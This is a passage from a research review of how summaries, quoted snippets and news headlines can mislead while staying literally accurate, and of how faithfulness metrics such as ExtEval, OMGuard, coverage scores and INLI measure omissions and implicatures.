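All of this evidence comes from news. Zhang and colleagues also examined 23 oracle summaries of medical papers and found nine coreference or discourse errors. This suggests that the problem is not limited to news, but the sample is too small to estimate a rate.

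### Existing measures and ExtEval

Zhang and colleagues compared the labels with ROUGE and four other existing automatic measures. FactCC is an entailment classifier. DAE checks whether the source entails each grammatical link between words in a summary sentence. QuestEval generates questions from one text and answers them from the other. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's representation of each word in context. The table shows how each measure correlates with each type of error. A positive number means the measure gave worse scores to summaries with the error. The last row is ExtEval, the researchers' own measure.

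| Measure | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Other misleading | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.05 | 0.03 | -0.07 | -0.14 | 0.03 | -0.04 |
| FactCC | -0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | -0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | -0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
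| ExtEval | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

The two entailment measures, FactCC and DAE, did badly because they check one sentence at a time, and these errors arise between sentences. FactCC's training data also included source sentences as examples of faithful text, so it learned to score copied sentences as faithful. Its average score was at least 0.90 out of 1 for every system except the clause-copying oracle.

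Some newer checks also miss these errors. *Averaging Bias* gave its model judges the source and a single summary sentence, so they couldn't have detected that "that's why" now follows the wrong sentence. A split-and-verify check might do better. If the splitter replaces "that" with what it refers to in the summary, the resulting claim is that the army team is going because most climbers fail, which the source doesn't support. The error in the steak summary would be harder to catch, because a splitter might well leave "that" unchanged if it found no clear referent.

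ExtEval has four parts. The first runs a coreference model, a program that groups words referring to the same thing, on the summary and the source and looks for words that it groups differently in the two. The second looks for groups whose first mention in the summary is a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man", when the source had introduced the person or thing earlier. The third looks for connecting words such as "but" or "however" whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and for clauses missing the preceding part of their sentence. The fourth measures the difference in average sentence sentiment between the summary and the source. ExtEval adds the four scores, of which the first three are each 0 or 1 and the fourth is between 0 and 1.

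ExtEval's correlation with the total is 0.54, well above BERTScore's 0.37, but most of that correlation comes from incomplete coreference and discourse, which are the most common errors and the easiest to find with simple rules. Of the 32 cases of incorrect coreference it flagged, 28 were real, but these were only 46.7% of the cases people found. It also doesn't distinguish incorrect from incomplete discourse. For other misleading information, its correlation is 0.04, and the sentiment part alone reaches only 0.14. These low correlations aren't surprising, since a summary can suggest the wrong winner of a contest while keeping the tone of the original report.

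The 0.54 is probably inflated too. Zhang and colleagues built ExtEval's lists of pronouns and connecting words from terms that were frequent in the data they tested it on. The annotators also saw coloured highlights from the coreference model that ExtEval uses, though they were warned that it makes mistakes. ExtEval's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 on the researchers' own data. On extractive summaries from another benchmark, its rank correlation with experts' ratings of consistency was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for BERTScore. The benchmark's ratings may cover a narrower range of faults, which could explain part of the drop.

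Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair the 28 incorrect coreferences automatically by replacing the misleading word with the first mention of the right person or thing in the source. This worked in 16 cases. In a summary about a North Korean ship held in Mexico, "They" in "They will soon be sent back" wrongly referred to the ship as well as its crew. The program replaced "They" with the crew, but introduced a small grammatical error.

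### How serious the errors are

Zhang and colleagues consider the three entailed types, which include unclear pronouns and slanted selection, less severe than false statements. They say it would be valid to treat these types separately, but they include them for completeness. They add that ambiguous text can lead to wrong readings, and they cite economists' research on how selecting and filtering facts can bias the news.

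How much harm an error does depends largely on whether the reader notices it. Most readers will realise that something is missing from a summary that opens with "But". The steak summary reads smoothly enough, and it leaves readers with a false belief about who won, as a false statement would. If so, the 30.3% figure overstates the harm, since most of the errors are incomplete references and connections, but the entailed but misleading summaries deserve as much concern as the false ones. The study can't confirm this, because its annotators had the source in front of them and nobody tested what people believed after reading only the summary.

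Another objection is that readers should take copied sentences as separate excerpts, not continuous prose. Zhang and colleagues assume that readers take them as continuous prose, which is reasonable for a summary but less so for a list of quotations. In such a list, the false connections matter less, but a missing referent or qualification is just as bad.

### Quoted passages in search and question answering

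Search and research tools often use quotations of this kind. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) says that Elicit, an AI research tool, shows extracted passages as supporting evidence, and notes that readers can misunderstand a claim taken out of context. Google shows an excerpt from a website as a direct answer at the top of some results. According to techyes' *Google search featured snippets update false premises consensus results*, a repost of a 2022 article from The Verge, Google presented a list of things not to do during a seizure as things to do in one of these answers. A Google executive said that preventing such errors depends on extracting enough context.

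No study seems to have had people label quoted passages in AI search or question answering for the five types of error. The closest is an automatic test in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2022 study. The paper covers deep research systems, in which several AI agents search the web and write a report with citations. For two of these systems, a model judge checked whether the source document supported each snippet the system had extracted word for word. The judge rejected 3.8% of the snippets from one system and 6.4% from the other, which the paper attributes to missing context.

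The true rates could be much higher, because this is an entailment check. Its prompt gives the top rating to a statement if most of its information is "supported by or extracted from the documents", and a copied snippet meets that condition by definition. Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human judgements only for sentences that the agents had written themselves. They also found that giving the report-writing agent raw snippets instead of another agent's notes raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%, though with standard errors of about four points. If developers adopt this change, the faithfulness of reports will depend more on whether the snippets keep their context.

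Larger studies of search don't directly measure how often copied text misrepresents its source. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations by ten AI models with web search and found that 30.6% distorted their source, but they graded sentences the models wrote, not passages they quoted. Nguyen (2021), in *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks*, rated 46 of Google's extracted answers about medicines at an average of 2.4 out of 5 for accuracy. She compared them with official medication guides, so a low rating could result from errors on the website rather than from the extraction.

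Research on extractive summaries still uses measures that reward copying. *StrucSum* (2025) cites the 2022 findings but uses FactCC, SummaC and a model judge to evaluate extractive summaries produced by GPT-4o-mini. SummaC will match each copied sentence with itself. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) warns of a spurious correlation between copying and faithfulness scores, and suggests basing subtler artificial errors on the five types.

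Some developers try to keep the context. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which calls its question answering "hallucination-free", includes a prompt that asks for the sentences that set up an answer and those that interpret it, preferably as one continuous paragraph. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited passage. It also requires a model to confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. The program can enforce the exact match, but it relies on the model's own report that the context was checked.

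The alternative is to rewrite each extract so that it makes sense on its own, as *From Articles to Premises* (2026) does with evidence from fact-checking articles. Its faithfulness score combines entailment with a penalty for copying, because entailment alone overrated extracts that the model had barely changed. Rewriting can restore a missing referent, but the model may also add something the source doesn't say, which copying was supposed to prevent.

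## News previews and summaries that leave out context

A newly written headline, like a copied extract, can mislead by leaving out context. On social media, people often see only a news preview (a headline with a picture) and share the link without opening the article. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied previews that are factually correct but give an impression the article doesn't support. One example pairs a picture with the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". A reader would probably think the army was keeping order, but the article is about a failed coup, and the soldiers were part of it.

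### What counts as a misleading omission

Li and colleagues compare what a reader would conclude from a news preview alone with what the same reader would conclude from the whole article. They call the preview misleading if the article would substantially correct or overturn the reader's view of what happened, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. A preview is not misleading if the article would only add detail, since every headline leaves out nearly everything in its article.

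Li and colleagues used language models in place of human readers. They took news items from VisualNews, a collection of articles with pictures, and dropped those whose headlines merely described a place or an object. GPT-4.1 wrote one interpretation from the preview and another from the article, then judged whether the two differed enough for the preview to count as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same items independently. The two models agreed on more than 84% of the items, and Li and colleagues kept only those. The resulting benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 1,000 set aside for testing.

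Three human annotators agreed with 94% of the labels in the test set. This figure is probably too high, because the annotators saw the model's interpretations and verdict before saying whether they agreed, which is easier than finding the problem unaided. The benchmark also can't show how common misleading previews are, since its makers chose the even split between misleading and non-misleading examples.

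Some of the labels are questionable. One preview shows Bernie Sanders with a headline about him campaigning in Columbia, South Carolina, on Monday. The article is about anger towards Wall Street in both parties, and the benchmark labels the preview misleading. But the reader learns something true about Sanders, which the article doesn't contradict, and is wrong only about the article's subject. Some of these "headlines" look like photo captions, which nobody expects to summarise an article. This is unsurprising because VisualNews comes from research on captioning news pictures. The Turkish preview is a much better example because it leaves the reader with a false belief about the soldiers.

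Li and colleagues also looked at why the 500 misleading previews in the test set mislead. Two experts defined five categories, and a model judge assigned each preview to one. Missing background and conditions accounted for about two thirds (323 by the paper's count). The other categories were misleading impressions of scale, missing viewpoints, misleading causes or timing, and everything else. Missing background is clearly the main cause, but it was likely to come first because the category is so broad. It includes earlier events, key people, later developments and outcomes, so it could also cover many previews that mislead about causes or timing.

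### Detecting and correcting misleading previews

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models the previews along with the full articles and asked which previews were misleading. They also trained their own model, OMGuard, from the smaller Qwen model in the table. The training data included both interpretations of each preview, and OMGuard learned to produce a verdict with an explanation.

| Model | Misleading previews caught | Other previews wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
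|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 32% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 19% | 79% |
| OMGuard (8B) | 88% | 16% | 86% |

Most of the models missed many misleading previews, and LLaVA never flagged one. The "Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not clearly do better. The small one caught more misleading previews than its ordinary counterpart but raised many more false alarms, and the large one raised more false alarms without catching more misleading previews. OMGuard caught the most, but its training labels came from the same two models as the test labels, which gave it an advantage. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on the labels without the interpretations and explanations, it caught 75% of the misleading previews.

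False alarms would matter more in practice than in this test. If one preview in ten were misleading, about 62% of OMGuard's flags would be wrong, compared with 32% for the large Qwen model. A newsroom checking its own headlines might accept that, but a platform that puts public warnings on posts probably couldn't.

A model corrects a preview by rewriting the headline and leaving the picture unchanged. Li and colleagues let both free and minimal rewrites add at most three words, but minimal rewrites must also keep the original style, tone and structure. GPT-5 fixed 78% of the 500 misleading previews with free rewrites and 54% with minimal ones, as judged by the same procedure that had produced the labels. One correction to the Sanders preview replaced "on Monday" with "amid bipartisan anti-Wall Street sentiment". At least one annotator still found the result misleading because the headline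 was still about a campaign stop.

Li and colleagues tested other models on the 265 previews that GPT-5 had fixed in both ways, so these results are for relatively easy cases. Given the explanation written during labelling, the large Qwen model fixed 90% with free rewrites and 77% with minimal ones. When it had to detect and explain the problem itself, it fixed only 56% and 46%. Telling a model only that a headline was misleading, without the reason, lowered the success rate to 17%. So the models could rewrite a headline well when told what was missing, but often failed to detect it themselves.

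OMGuard fixed 75% unaided under both sets of rules, but its "minimal" rewrites changed much of the original wording. Their ROUGE overlap with the original headlines was 29 out of 100, compared with 62 for GPT-5's. Li and colleagues criticise other models for succeeding by ignoring the editing rules, but by this measure OMGuard did the same.

Sometimes a preview misleads mainly because of its picture. Li and colleagues used a model to sort previews into those that a new headline could fix and those in which the picture dominates the reader's impression. Free rewrites fixed 88% of the first group and 46% of the second. One preview was about David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist murdered after winning an injunction against a newspaper that was publishing names of gay people. Police attributed the killing to a personal dispute, though activists doubted this. A new headline gave both views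 and noted that no link to the injunction had been confirmed, but the picture of the newspaper still suggested one. In a small trial on 20 such previews, computer-generated pictures fixed 90%. Li and colleagues don't recommend putting invented pictures in the news, and suggest that editors choose more representative ones from their archives.

### Precision and coverage

An entailment check would find few problems with these headlines because it measures only precision, the share of a text's claims that the source supports. It does not detect facts that the text leaves out.

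Coverage, also called recall, starts from the source instead:

coverage = number of relevant facts the text states correctly ÷ number of relevant facts in the source

The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a notice contains six relevant facts. A company is recalling 12,000 heaters, which it sold between January and March. Two of them caught fire, nobody was hurt, owners should unplug their heaters at once, and they can get a refund. Three invented summaries would score as follows:

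| Summary | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentions only the recall of 12,000 heaters | 1/1 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% | 0.29 |
| B includes all six points but gets the number of fires wrong | 5/6 = 83% | 5/6 = 83% | 0.83 |
| C includes everything except the advice to unplug the heaters | 5/5 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% | 0.91 |

A and C tie for first on precision, and B comes last. Counting coverage moves A to the bottom, as it should, but C still ranks first even though it leaves out the advice that owners most need. C would get the same score if it had left out the dates of sale instead. Weighting the facts by importance can fix this. If the advice counts as much as the other five facts together, C's coverage falls to 50% and its F1 score to 0.67, below B's. But someone has to choose the weights, and people may reasonably disagree about them.

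Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured coverage using data from Formula 1 motor racing, where a program can list the relevant facts. Models had to explain decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. The program used timing records to determine what each explanation should include, such as the number of stops, the lap of each stop and the types of tyre. A language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and another program checked them against the records. Santillana compared models in English, Spanish and Portuguese on a sample of 207 of the dataset's 7,253 decisions.

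| Model | Language | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | English | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Portuguese | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

In Portuguese, the most precise frontier model, Grok 4.3, covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last of six models by F1. This is the paper's most prominent finding, but it holds only in that language, where Grok's precision was 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's. In English, Grok covered 0.84 of the facts and came first by F1, although a content filter had blocked about a third of its English inputs, so it wasn't scored on quite the same questions as most of the other models. The broader claim that coverage changes the rankings is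 better supported. In both Spanish and Portuguese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision of the six models and the highest F1.

Santillana found a similar pattern in weather forecasts written from official records. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models, at 0.86, but it covered 85% of the facts, while the other four covered about half.

In another experiment, Santillana asked five models to state every fact they could support. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the low coverage. But it is odd that models included so much less when asked to include everything, and a measurement error could explain the drop. Santillana reports having at one point counted failed requests to the claim extractor as zeros, which lowered coverage and reversed a ranking until the answers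 were rescored. It would be worth repeating the experiment before drawing conclusions from it.

The check also ignores claims of kinds not on its list of facts, which is complete only for the kinds the program was designed to derive. One model got a perfect precision score even though it named Verstappen as a protected teammate and mentioned a title fight, neither of which was in its input data.

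A complete list can also help improve a text. Santillana returned the contradicted claims and the missing facts to GPT-5.4-mini and had it revise its explanations. Precision rose from 0.64 to 0.88. The paper also claims an improvement in coverage but gives no figure.

### When there is no complete list

Most sources don't come with a list of relevant facts. Santillana suggests measuring how much a model's precision rises when it has the source instead of answering from memory, and testing whether this rise tracks coverage. This measure seems unlikely to work well for omissions, because a model that copied one safe fact from the source and stopped would have perfect precision and show a large improvement while covering almost nothing.

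A short list of essential facts is more promising. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) takes this approach to study assistants that store their users' preferences. It uses 100 scenarios with information critical to a decision, and counts an omission only if two judges agree that a critical item is missing. With a neutral memory, five models left out such an item in 4% to 16% of answers. In one of the other memory conditions, the rates were 12% to 64%, and most of these omissions were silent. The better models' low rates with a neutral memory are consistent with JANUS, a test of text written for institutions, which found that models seldom omit facts. For the heater notice, the list might contain only the fire risk and the advice to unplug the heater. Two people would agree on that more easily than on weights for six facts, though the list would miss less obvious omissions.

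For long texts, annotators can describe in their own words what a summary leaves out. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries by older models, sorted such comments into omissions of characters, events, details, relationships and themes. It found that GPT-4-Turbo and Mixtral tended to leave out crucial characters, and that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the book's ending. Comments like these can reveal omissions that a prepared list would miss, but they depend on what each annotator notices, so they are better for finding types of omission than for comparing rates.

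Researchers can also test whether a summary leads to the same decision as its source. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) had a language model classify Japanese medical videos on YouTube as real or fake. The model did best with full transcripts. With summaries or selected passages, it more often mistook fake videos for real ones. The summaries contained fewer emotional, social and conversational cues, and medical and institutional terms stood out more, which may have made the videos seem more authoritative. A list of the medical claims in each video wouldn't have included those cues, so measuring how many claims the summary covered would have missed the loss. The result of such a test applies only to the decision tested, so a summary that is adequate for spotting fake videos may still leave out what a patient needs.

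### The reader's interpretation and the evidence

*RCMN* (Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding; Yi, 2026) extends the comparison of interpretations beyond headlines. Yi defines misleadingness as how far the interpretation a message encourages diverges from the one the relevant evidence and context support, whether or not its individual statements are true. One example is a social media post with accurate figures showing that a measure of poverty fell under Donald Trump and rose under Joe Biden. The post encourages readers to credit or blame each president's policies, but doesn't account for the pandemic or the temporary relief programmes.

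Yi's definition compares a message with the evidence, while faithfulness compares it with its source. A summary that accurately conveyed the poverty post would therefore be faithful to it but still misleading by Yi's definition. To adapt the definition to faithfulness, one would ask whether the summary encourages the same interpretation as its source. Li and colleagues do much the same with headlines and articles.

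Yi's dataset contains 2,216 messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each is annotated with its likely interpretation, the warranted interpretation, the main way it misleads, its emotional intensity and its apparent intent. Among messages with a main misleading mechanism, that mechanism was omission or selective presentation in 17.6%, behind unsupported inference (24.8%) and exaggeration (22.8%). Omission may play a larger role than this figure suggests, since each message gets only one main mechanism and readers often draw an unsupported inference because something is missing, as in the poverty post.

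Yi then gave five models the claim and a short description of its context, but not the evidence. Between 84% and 97% of the interpretations they wrote fully matched the reference interpretation. The models were much worse at identifying omission, with F1 scores from 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B to 0.46 for Claude Fable 5. This makes sense, because a model can work out what a message suggests from its wording but needs the evidence to know what is missing. A faithfulness check should be easier because the source is available, but many of the models Li and colleagues tested missed omissions even with the full article.

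The dataset has weaknesses as a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence for the annotations and was also one of the five models tested. It scored 0.97 at recognising persuasive intent, while none of the others exceeded 0.62, and its role in preparing the material may partly explain the gap. Only 63 of the messages are not misleading, so the benchmark is a weak test of false alarms. A model proposed the "likely" interpretations and human annotators checked them, but Yi didn't ask ordinary readers what they took the messages to mean.

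### Journalists' grades for AI assistants

Experienced journalists don't need a list of facts to judge whether a text gives enough context. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated one of the largest studies of this kind, and the BBC led it. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Their journalists graded more than 3,000 answers, according to a page of the same name by DW, one of the broadcasters.

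The EBU report treats context and editorialising (adding comment or judgement to the news) as separate criteria from accuracy, sourcing and the distinction between opinion and fact. An answer could therefore be accurate in every statement and still do badly for lack of context.

The best-known results don't show how often answers left out context. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, but this figure combines all the criteria. EBU (2025) reports sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%, so these two alone could account for the 45%. The figure is therefore not a rate of missing context or of unfaithful summaries. The grades also depend on how much context each journalist thinks an answer needs, which may well vary between newsrooms and languages.

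The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. Significant issues appeared in 37% of their answers to the BBC's questions, down from 51%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The results are more than a year old, and the companies have since released newer models. The EBU wanted to repeat the study regularly, but no second international round seems to have appeared.

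None of these studies measured what people believed after reading a text that left something out. Experiments on AI and memory that use false details don't show this either. For example, *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot slipped small falsehoods into conversations. Its users formed more false memories and remembered less correct information. An omission might have a weaker effect because it gives people nothing false to remember, or it might be harder to resist because there is no false statement to notice. Researchers could test this by giving one group a full account and another the same account without one important fact, then asking both groups what happened and what they would do about it.

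## Statements that imply more than they say

A badly chosen word can make a true statement misleading. If all ten patients in a trial improved, it follows that some did, but anyone who reads only "Some patients improved" will probably conclude that others did not. That conclusion is an implicature. Entailment checks may accept a summary that implies something its source rules out, or reject a summary for stating what its source plainly implied.

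### Grice's maxims

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than they literally say. He assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and described this cooperation as a set of maxims, which Davies (2000) lists under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner).

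Davies gives the example of someone who asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other person replies that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question. But the asker assumes it is relevant and concludes that there is no milk left and that the other person will buy some.

The maxims of Quantity and Quality together explain what "Some patients improved" implies. A writer who knew that all the patients had improved should have said so, since "all" is more informative than "some" and no longer. The reader therefore infers either that some patients didn't improve or that the writer lacked evidence about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes how these maxims can conflict, so that a speaker must choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying more than the evidence supports.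 In a summary of a finished trial, the reader will assume that the writer had the results, and so will naturally infer that not all the patients improved.

"She took the drug and recovered" entails only that both events happened. According to the encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature*, "and" usually also suggests that they happened in that order. Many readers will also infer that the drug cured her, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention the drug. If the source says that she would have recovered anyway, the sentence is true but misleading.

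Grice called an implicature generalised if a word or phrase usually carries it, as "some" carries "not all". A particularised implicature depends much more on the situation. *Conversational Implicature* gives the example of an employer hiring a philosopher who asks a teacher about a student and is told only "Charla reads a lot". The employer will conclude that the teacher doesn't think much of Charla, though the same words could be praise for a seven-year-old. A program could look for generalised implicatures with a list of words, but to find the one about Charla it would need to know what question the teacher was answering.

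### Presupposition

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Unlike an implicature, a presupposition usually remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" both still presuppose that it did.

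Implicatures are also easier to take back. A speaker can say "The knave stole most of the tarts; in fact, he stole them all" without contradiction, but "The knave stole most of the tarts, but there was no knave" makes no sense.

A plain statement usually entails what it presupposes, so a good check should reject "The company has stopped hiding its losses" if the source never says the company hid any. Denials are harder to check. Suppose an auditor's report covers only a company's tax payments, and a summary says, "The report does not establish whether the company has stopped hiding its losses." A check based only on what the report does and doesn't establish may accept this sentence, but readers will believe that the company hid its losses.

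### Strict and lenient rules

A faithfulness check can be too strict about implicatures, as the judge's prompt in *Averaging Bias* shows. The prompt accepts only claims that the source directly supports or "trivially" entails, and it rules out "unsupported inferences". If a reporter asks a minister whether she will stand for election again, and she replies that she has promised her children a normal life, most people would call a summary accurate if it said she indicated she would not stand. A judge that follows the prompt could well reject that summary, because she never says so. Indirect answers like hers are common in interviews, meetings and medical consultations, and a summariser could score better by repeating them than by reporting what the speaker meant.

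More lenient rules avoid this but let misleading summaries through. The guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a summary sentence as consistent even if it omits details, uses broader terms or draws "reasonable implications". If all ten patients in a source improved, "Some patients improved" would probably pass, because it only omits a detail and uses a broader term. The guidelines also require the source to support any implications "explicitly", which is hard to apply because a statement with explicit support isn't an implication.

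*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* uses separate labels for explicit and implicit support. Support is explicit if the source contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in the sentence, and implicit if the source entails the sentence in some other way. For example, one article says that the city of Eugene won the 2021 athletics world championships and that Osaka's 2007 championships were "also awarded without a bidding process". A summary adds that this was not the first time, which the article supports but never states. The annotators gave the implicit label to 13% of sentences. They treated knowledge of how people use language as part of the source, so they could accept what the source implied as well as what it stated.

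Separating the two kinds of support can save work. When GPT-5 had access to relevant web pages, it judged more than 60% of the sentences to have explicit support, and under 4% of these were unfaithful, so people could concentrate on the rest. But the labels apply only to what a summary states. "Some patients improved" would still count as faithful, whatever it implied about the other patients.

### INLI

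*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari et al., 2025) introduces INLI (Implied Natural Language Inference), a dataset for training entailment classifiers on implied meaning. It has 10,000 short premises, each with four hypotheses. In one premise, Diane asks Sophie whether she wants to go to a party that night, and Sophie replies that she is too tired.

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| Sophie claims to be too tired. | explicit entailment |
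| Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening. | implied entailment |
| The party will take place outside. | neutral |
| Sophie is excited to attend the party this evening. | contradiction |

An explicit entailment follows from the words and grammar of the premise. An implied entailment requires a further inference, which may involve logic, world knowledge, figurative language or the conventions of conversation. Implied entailment is much broader than implicature, as Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge, so a classifier could do well on it through ordinary deduction.

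The material came from four existing datasets, two of indirect answers to questions and two of social situations and the norms that apply to them. Gemini-Pro, a language model, turned each item into a premise and an implied entailment. It then produced the other three hypotheses by changing as few words of the implied entailment as it could, so that a classifier couldn't tell them apart by topic, and paraphrased most of the hypotheses to remove stylistic clues. The paper's six authors checked 200 premise–hypothesis pairs, three people to a pair, and the majority label matched the dataset's for 93.5% of them.

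Havaldar and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish implied from explicit entailments and ran it on four older datasets. They then trained a separate model on each dataset and tested whether these models recognised the entailments in INLI.

| Training dataset | Share of its entailments classed as implied | Explicit entailments in INLI recognised | Implied entailments in INLI recognised |
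|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.33% | 94.3% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 3.68% | 96.5% | 52.8% |
| WANLI | 5.48% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| ANLI | 15.66% | 98.3% | 71.4% |

Three of the four models rejected about half of what the premises implied. The model trained on ANLI did best. This may be because ANLI has the most implied entailments, but its deliberate difficulty may also have helped.

The shares in the second column are probably too low. Two annotators checked 80 of the classifier's decisions, half of them "implied" and half "explicit", and agreed with 92% on average. If the classifier was wrong equally often about both labels, about 8% of the many entailments it called explicit were really implied. The true shares would then be about 11% for MNLI and 16% for SNLI, so implied entailments would still be a small minority.

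Large language models also had trouble with INLI. Given eight examples, GPT-4 chose the correct label out of four for 75.3% of all hypotheses but only 64.5% of implied entailments. Gemini-Pro scored 77.0% and 62.8%, even though it had written the data. Claude 3 Sonnet did better on implied entailments (73.8%) than overall (68.6%), although Havaldar and colleagues say that every model did worse on them. A much smaller model trained on INLI reached 88.5% on implied entailments, compared with 94% for people.

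The large models in that test are now old, and some of their errors, such as calling an implied entailment explicit, wouldn't matter in a faithfulness check. In *One Sentence, Two Embeddings*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2025) asked only whether the premise entailed the hypothesis. Gemini 1.5 Pro still accepted only 80.3% of implied entailments, compared with 97.9% of explicit ones.

Training on INLI can make a check accept too many hypotheses. Oda and colleagues tested a simple model that accepts a hypothesis if its numerical representation is close enough to the premise's. When trained on INLI instead of SNLI and MNLI, the model accepted 69.1% of implied entailments, up from 49.0%, but it also wrongly accepted 33% of neutral hypotheses, up from 26%. Havaldar and colleagues further trained a larger model on INLI and found that it lost little accuracy on older datasets. On MNLI, for example,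 its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 91.4%.

Some of the labels could teach a classifier to accept overstatement. In one premise, Maya tells her sister Chloe that she can't donate a kidney to her and braces herself for a "wave of emotions". The dataset labels it an implied entailment that Maya realised her choice would probably "devastate" Chloe, but nothing in the premise is that strong. Havaldar and colleagues warn that training on conversations and social situations may not carry over to medical or legal text.

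Before a classifier can recognise an implication, the check has to find the passage that contains it. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2024) tested four models that represent sentences as points in space, with similar sentences close together. Each test compared a statement, such as "I want to order a pizza", with a hint at it ("I am really hungry") and a denial of it ("I don't want to order pizza"). The hint was closer to the statement than the denial was in less than 4% of tests. Newer models may do better, but a check that retrieves evidence by similarity could easily miss a passage that only implies the claim.

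INLI therefore helps with the minister example, where a check rejects a summary for stating what the source implied. It doesn't help with "Some patients improved", because it tests whether a premise supports what a hypothesis states, not what the hypothesis implies.

### Checking what a summary implies

A model trained on INLI could take the summary, rather than the source, as its premise and list what the summary implies. A second step would check each implication against the source. For "Some patients improved", the list would include "Not all the patients improved", which contradicts a source in which all ten improved.

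No published measure seems to score each implicature separately. The study of news previews by Li and colleagues comes closest, but it gives one verdict on the whole preview.

Such a measure would need a model that can reliably find implicatures, and longer reasoning can make models worse at this. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, presented models with a speaker who says "Some boys play" and asked whether they would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all boys play". For each model, the researchers varied only how much it reasoned before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning led to fewer "not all" readings of "some", fewer "not both" readings of "or", or both. For "some", the drop was 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and 21 in GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V4 drew the "not all" inference more often with reasoning, and the direction of the effect for Claude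 Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

Kou and colleagues also interrupted models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-8B chose "not all" 36% of the time before any reasoning, 52% after the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and 1% at the end. Its reasoning seems to include the everyday reading of "some" early on and later rule it out because, strictly speaking, "some" is compatible with "all". This is logically correct, but a faithfulness check has to account for what readers will believe.

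Reasoning helped with inferences that depend more on context, raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 22.2 points on presuppositions. Nobody seems to have tested whether these results carry over to faithfulness checks. If they do, a judge that reasons at length may be better at identifying what the minister meant but worse at identifying what is wrong with "Some patients improved".

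The closest test asked whether sentences with "some" or "or" were adequate descriptions, which is nearly what a faithfulness judge has to decide. After full reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the expected answer only 1.2% of the time. An instruction tailored to the task raised this to 3.5%, and taking the model's answer after 128 tokens raised it to 20.5%. Qwen3-8B is a small model, but the results suggest a better prompt may not be enough.

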